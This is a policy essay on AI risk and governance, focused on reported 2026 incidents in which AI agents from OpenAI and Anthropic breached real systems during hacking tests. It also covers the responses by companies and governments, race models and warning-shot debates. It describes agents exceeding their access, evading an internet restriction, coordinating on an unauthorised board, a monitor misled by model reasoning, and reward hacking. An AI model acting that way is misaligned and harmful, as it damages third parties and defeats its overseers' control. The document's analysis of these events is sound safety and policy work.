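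The reply to Casper and colleagues is that rules made without good evidence also do harm. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any system whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. About a year later, companies found that they could improve systems greatly by letting them calculate for longer when answering a question, and the threshold did not count those calculations. A law based on that threshold would have used the wrong measure. Rules can also favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and restrictions on publishing can keep useful tools from researchers who look for flaws.

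Some warnings about AI have also been false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but critics later cited it as proof that such warnings were publicity.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a government cannot justify restricting people's freedom on the basis of these probabilities to citizens who disagree. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, but nobody has a set of similar cases for extinction by AI, or an accepted theory from which to calculate the odds. Forecasters with good records on elections have not shown that they can judge such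 rare events.

The critics are right that the probabilities are unreliable, as the two AI Impacts questions illustrate. But an unreliable probability doesn't justify doing nothing either. Their objection is a much stronger argument against burdensome restrictions such as bans than against incident reports, which would be useful even if the risk of extinction were zero.

Another argument for waiting doesn't rely on AI being far away. According to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, the researcher Rohin Shah expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and people to learn from those failures. Aviation developed this way. The United States had no federal rules for aircraft until 1926, 23 years after the Wrights' first flight, and investigators learned from crashes that each killed a few people. Wiener's example of nuclear war is the opposite case. Whether AI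 is more like aviation depends on whether its early failures are small, visible and similar in kind to the large ones.

One compromise is to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger which action. For example, a government could require a developer to restrict access to a system within a week of independent testers finding that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. People who disagree about when that will happen, or whether it ever will, can still agree on the rule, and those who expect it never to happen should have little reason to object. Etzioni named warning signs, which he called canaries, but left it until later to decide who would act on them and how.

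## AI incident reports and the response to them

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The damage was limited, so these incidents are an early test of Rohin Shah's expectation that people would learn from small failures before large ones happened.

### When the breaches happened and when people noticed

Before AI companies release their models, they measure how well the models can hack. In a common type of test, the model has to find a secret on another computer in a practice network. The testers switch off the filters that block hacking in released products to see what the model can do. This is safe only if the practice network is sealed off from the rest of the world.

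According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's AI agents (systems that carry out many steps without supervision) compromised part of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes what followed. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July OpenAI found signs of an attack inside its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the attackers were its own agents.

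OpenAI's public statement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found that three of its Claude models had broken into three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

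| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems | January 2026 | August | September |
| Three other Claude models attacked three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |

The first incident went undiscovered for about seven months, the next group for up to three months and the last for about a week. The first half of 2026 therefore seemed calm partly because people had not yet noticed the incidents. They also discovered them in reverse order, since the July attack led them to the April ones and then to the one in January. Someone following the news would have seen a sudden cluster of breaches, much of it produced by a burst of searching.

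If someone at Anthropic had applied the rule of three in early July, with 141,006 runs and no known breach, they would have estimated a breach rate of at most 1 in 47,000. The search later found breaches in six runs, or 1 in 23,500, twice that limit. Four of the six attacked the same organisation in the same test, so they were hardly independent. The rule is valid only if somebody would have noticed a failure, but Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. If reviewers had looked at one run in ten, they would have had a 53% chance of missing all six.

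Neither of the two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected the breaches. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic found the breaches itself, but only after learning from another company's incident what to look for.

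Other testers reported incidents too. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems.

A safeguard can also be missing for a long time without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August. A blog post on ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic lowered an earlier safety assessment as a result. Because the filters were off for these chats, eleven months without a known disaster were not evidence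 that they worked.

The Hugging Face attack seems to have had a warning period. Axios reported that OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks earlier, and CyberScoop reported that the company resumed its tests on 7 July, four days before the compromise began. Independent researchers from METR and Redwood Research later wrote a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July. That excludes the earlier weeks and the six days before OpenAI noticed anything, the periods that matter most for judging its vigilance.

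After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched 481 million records, including those from training and many other kinds of test. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence of safety than the earlier lack of reports, because the method demonstrably catches breaches of this kind. But its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed harm that left none.

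### What the companies did next

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its search began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the test and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check that their networks are sealed and to tell the model which targets are off limits. By the end of August it had resumed its tests and most of the training.

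OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that about three weeks after that run started, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. By the end of September it had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

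Both companies made these costly decisions soon after the incidents, so the breaches did make them more careful. A company that has repaired a fault has good reason to continue, so restarting is not in itself a sign of complacency. The September incident suggests that OpenAI's first round of repairs was incomplete, though OpenAI made that incident public within about five days.

Anthropic was also on alert before the breaches came to light. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Many of these faults let a model earn rewards by cheating, which Anthropic has found can make models more willing to do harm. But the security work overlooked tests, especially those that outside partners ran. A general measure of how worried the company's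 staff were would not have revealed this gap.

Later models behaved better in Anthropic's simulation of the most serious incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

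### What governments did next

In the weeks after the breaches, many Anthropic employees and some of its leaders signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for coordination on the speed of AI development. On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Neither company can carry out the other two proposals alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

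On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, far less time than the European Union took to pass its AI Act. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. By early October the federal government had responded to the incidents without requiring anyone to slow down.

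State laws went further in being binding. California's law on safety plans and incident reports has applied since January 2026, and New York's law for developers of advanced AI takes effect in January 2027. However, both states adopted these laws in 2025, before the breaches, so the laws cannot be a response to them. They instead suggest that legislators sometimes act before a disaster.

### Were the models "rogue"?

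News reports often called the Hugging Face attack the work of rogue AI. People who object to the word "rogue" point out that the agents were trying to do what OpenAI had asked. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that they acted only to solve the test, without malice. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. CyberScoop reported that the attack came mainly from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. On this account, the agents resemble Norbert Wiener's hypothetical bottle factory, which ruins its owner by following his instructions.

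The objection is right about motive but leaves out how the agents organised themselves. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents took part, rather than the one or two previously assumed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A group of programs can escape supervision in this way even if their only goal is a good test score.

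Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents changed within weeks. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had believed the targets were part of the exercise. It was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped its attack after recognising that a target was real.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what the models had written. Its researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic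 called the pattern biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that allowed it to continue.

The reassuring case also became weaker when researchers reran the newest model. It continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic had at first treated the stop as a sign that the model was safe, which is the mistake people made about the lucky mission manager in the NASA experiments. To its credit, Anthropic tested its own explanation and published the correction.

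The choice of words matters because different words suggest different remedies. Engineers can close an open internet connection, but if the problem is the model's reasoning, that fault will still be there the next time a barrier fails. The reasoning can also disable other barriers. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or hidden its actions, so "rogue" is misleading if it suggests any of those. "Misconfiguration" is also misleading if it suggests that the models behaved well.

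### Would a bigger shock change more?

Many people who work on AI policy expect a warning shot to make strict rules possible. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that they rely on this too much. People may not recognise an AI disaster as one, because a cyberattack planned with AI looks much like the work of skilled criminals. By the time investigators establish AI's role, public attention may have moved on. A shock may also concern the wrong issue. If the first big scandal is a faked video or a wave of redundancies, politicians will write rules for that issue and listen to the groups who already work on it. Leicht adds that near misses have very little political effect.

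The breaches of 2026 only partly support Leicht. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, which fits his worry about missed warnings. But Hugging Face identified its attackers as AI agents within days, and breaches with limited damage still led to a White House accord. His worry about narrow responses has held up better so far, since many of the companies' fixes concern test environments.

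*Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. It argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes beforehand. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could blame it on criminals or argue that smarter AI is the cure. It also casts doubt on whether people respond well to shocks. For example, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after Covid-19, even though the virus may have leaked from a laboratory.

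*The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that small warnings might make matters worse. In its account, the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it but keep dismissing the same alarm when better evidence arrives. This is a version of the cry-wolf effect in which the danger grows between alarms. The name refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

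The companion pages predicted that AI systems trying a little harder to escape would not be news. That prediction failed in 2026, when such attempts led to international coverage, independent investigations and pauses in training. The authors could correctly reply that governments still did not stop the development of more powerful AI, the response they think necessary. But someone who thinks the danger is smaller would not count the lack of a halt as a failure to respond.

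Their comparison with spaceflight is harder to dismiss. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause and redesign it. The argument is that AI developers cannot do this because they train their models without understanding how they work. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but it did learn something by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment gave Anthropic more than guesswork to go on, though far less than NASA's understanding of its wiring.

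Events in 2026 also give some support to Katja Grace's view that concern can grow through argument and evidence without a disaster. Anthropic's security work began in the spring, and the state laws date from 2025. But the stricter pauses came only after the breaches, so visible incidents seem to have prompted action that argument had not.

### A race in which the disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a formal reason why even a frightening event might not slow AI development. In its model, two rivals race to deploy a very powerful AI. The winner takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but if it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

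Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each side 1,000.

- The side that deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130.
- The side that lets its rival deploy expects −0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Both figures are large losses, but deploying first is better by 70. If a warning shot convinces both sides that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 2,000, the figures become −330 and −400, still 70 apart. The loss from the catastrophe cancels out because each side bears it whoever deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which companies deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". The region runs from 12.5 to 262.5 in this example and grows with the size of the catastrophe.

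A warning shot can speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a company gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%. If it estimates the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000, letting the rival win carries an expected loss of 300, and deploying first is better by 170. If a warning shot raises the estimated loss to 2,000, the advantage of deploying first rises to 270.

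The result depends on what people learn from the warning shot. Tan treats it mainly as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be, but the breaches of 2026 were evidence of how likely the companies' own systems are to misbehave. If both sides lower their estimates of the chance of safety from 80% to 40%, the advantage of deploying first falls from 70 to 30. A company that puts its own system's chance of being safe at 70% and its rival's at 80% does better by letting the rival go first. So a shock can slow the race in this model, but if the prize is large, the shock must change people's estimates a great deal.

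A more basic limitation is that the calculation compares deploying only with letting a rival deploy at the same moment. If both sides wait, neither loses anything, and safety research continues. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes a choice made before the race starts, while his describes a race already under way. The pauses in 2026 don't settle the disagreement, because companies paused training and tests without having to give up a decisive prize.

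Tan thinks a shock would help if it led governments to change the rewards. In the example, a penalty of 350 that only the deploying side pays when its system is unsafe would remove the advantage of going first, because a 20% chance of paying 350 is an expected penalty of 70. The penalty would have to be 2,000 to match the full loss to both sides. Going first would also stop being worthwhile if the winner agreed to give the loser at least about 44% of the prize. The White House accord includes neither a penalty nor an agreement to share the prize, so by Tan's reasoning it should have little effect on the race.

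### Drift or learning inside AI companies

In Tan's account, companies understand the danger and go ahead anyway, but Barkett and colleagues argue that people inside AI companies gradually stop seeing it. They find all four conditions for the normalization of deviance in the industry. Competition creates production pressure, and each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to defend. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases, and companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

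Anthropic's own account contains evidence of such pressure. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false positives, which left faulty tasks in use for longer. But Anthropic noticed the problem, stopped adding tasks for a month and rebuilt its checks, which suggests that it learned from the experience.

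Barkett and colleagues admit that researchers' resignations over safety and companies' revisions of their policies could be signs of drift, or of organisations adapting under difficult conditions. They also accept that AI companies are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were. They suggest studying the testimony of former employees, but this would help only if the study also included those who stayed, since people who resign in protest are the most likely to report falling standards.

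The test of whether rule changes follow competition or new safety information gave a mixed result for the booster seals. It also considers the direction of the changes. Drift should make the rules more permissive, with more allowance for competitors, while learning should make limits on dangerous capabilities tighter or more precise.

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this promise for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), any slowdown now depends on rivals taking verifiable measures. These changes suggest that the policy's main commitment has drifted.

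Other parts of the new policy suggest that Anthropic is learning. The policy introduced regular risk reports, and in the August report Anthropic disclosed the missing filters and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. In the summer Anthropic paused some of its training after receiving new safety information, although it had weakened its promise to do so.

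The test also leaves out a third possibility, that a company knowingly changes a rule because of its competitors. The change to the pause commitment was public and openly concerned with competitors, whereas drift is supposed to happen unnoticed. A company that decides it cannot risk stopping alone is closer to Tan's model than to Barkett's. A single revision cannot show a trend. A fair test would cover many revisions by several companies and compare their dates with those of incidents and rival releases. The people who judge whether a rule became stricter should not know what happened just before the revision.

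### Preparing to respond without a forecast

If nobody can predict which AI crisis will come first, governments could build abilities that would be useful in many different crises. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of Britain, which ranked pandemic influenza first on its official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. Its planners did not anticipate how much Covid-19 would spread through people without symptoms.

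The method begins with scenarios chosen for variety rather than likelihood. In one, an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented computers. Planners then ask who would detect the incident, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers that agency would need. For each ability, such as shutting down a service or coordinating with allies, they judge whether it would help, whether the government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it.

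In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 abilities and thought all but one would usually need preparation. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 at once. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of those 12 ready, and the chances were independent, its chance of having all 12 ready would be only 28%.

The most widely useful abilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system was decisive in 32%. A government that developed only the most often useful abilities could therefore lack the ones it needs in the worst cases.

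The researchers consider these rankings tentative. They assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two people making each judgment, and a different team might choose different scenarios. American planners once drew up 15 national emergency scenarios, 12 of them involving terrorism, and their list of needs was skewed toward terrorism too. The method also assumes a generally competent government and does not cover when to pay for expensive preparations.

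Some of its recommendations are easy enough to adopt without settling those questions. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking in advance which contacts at AI companies and allied governments would take part in a response. They also point out that laws requiring companies to report incidents depend on someone in government being able to act on the reports. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out between themselves that they were dealing with the same attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.
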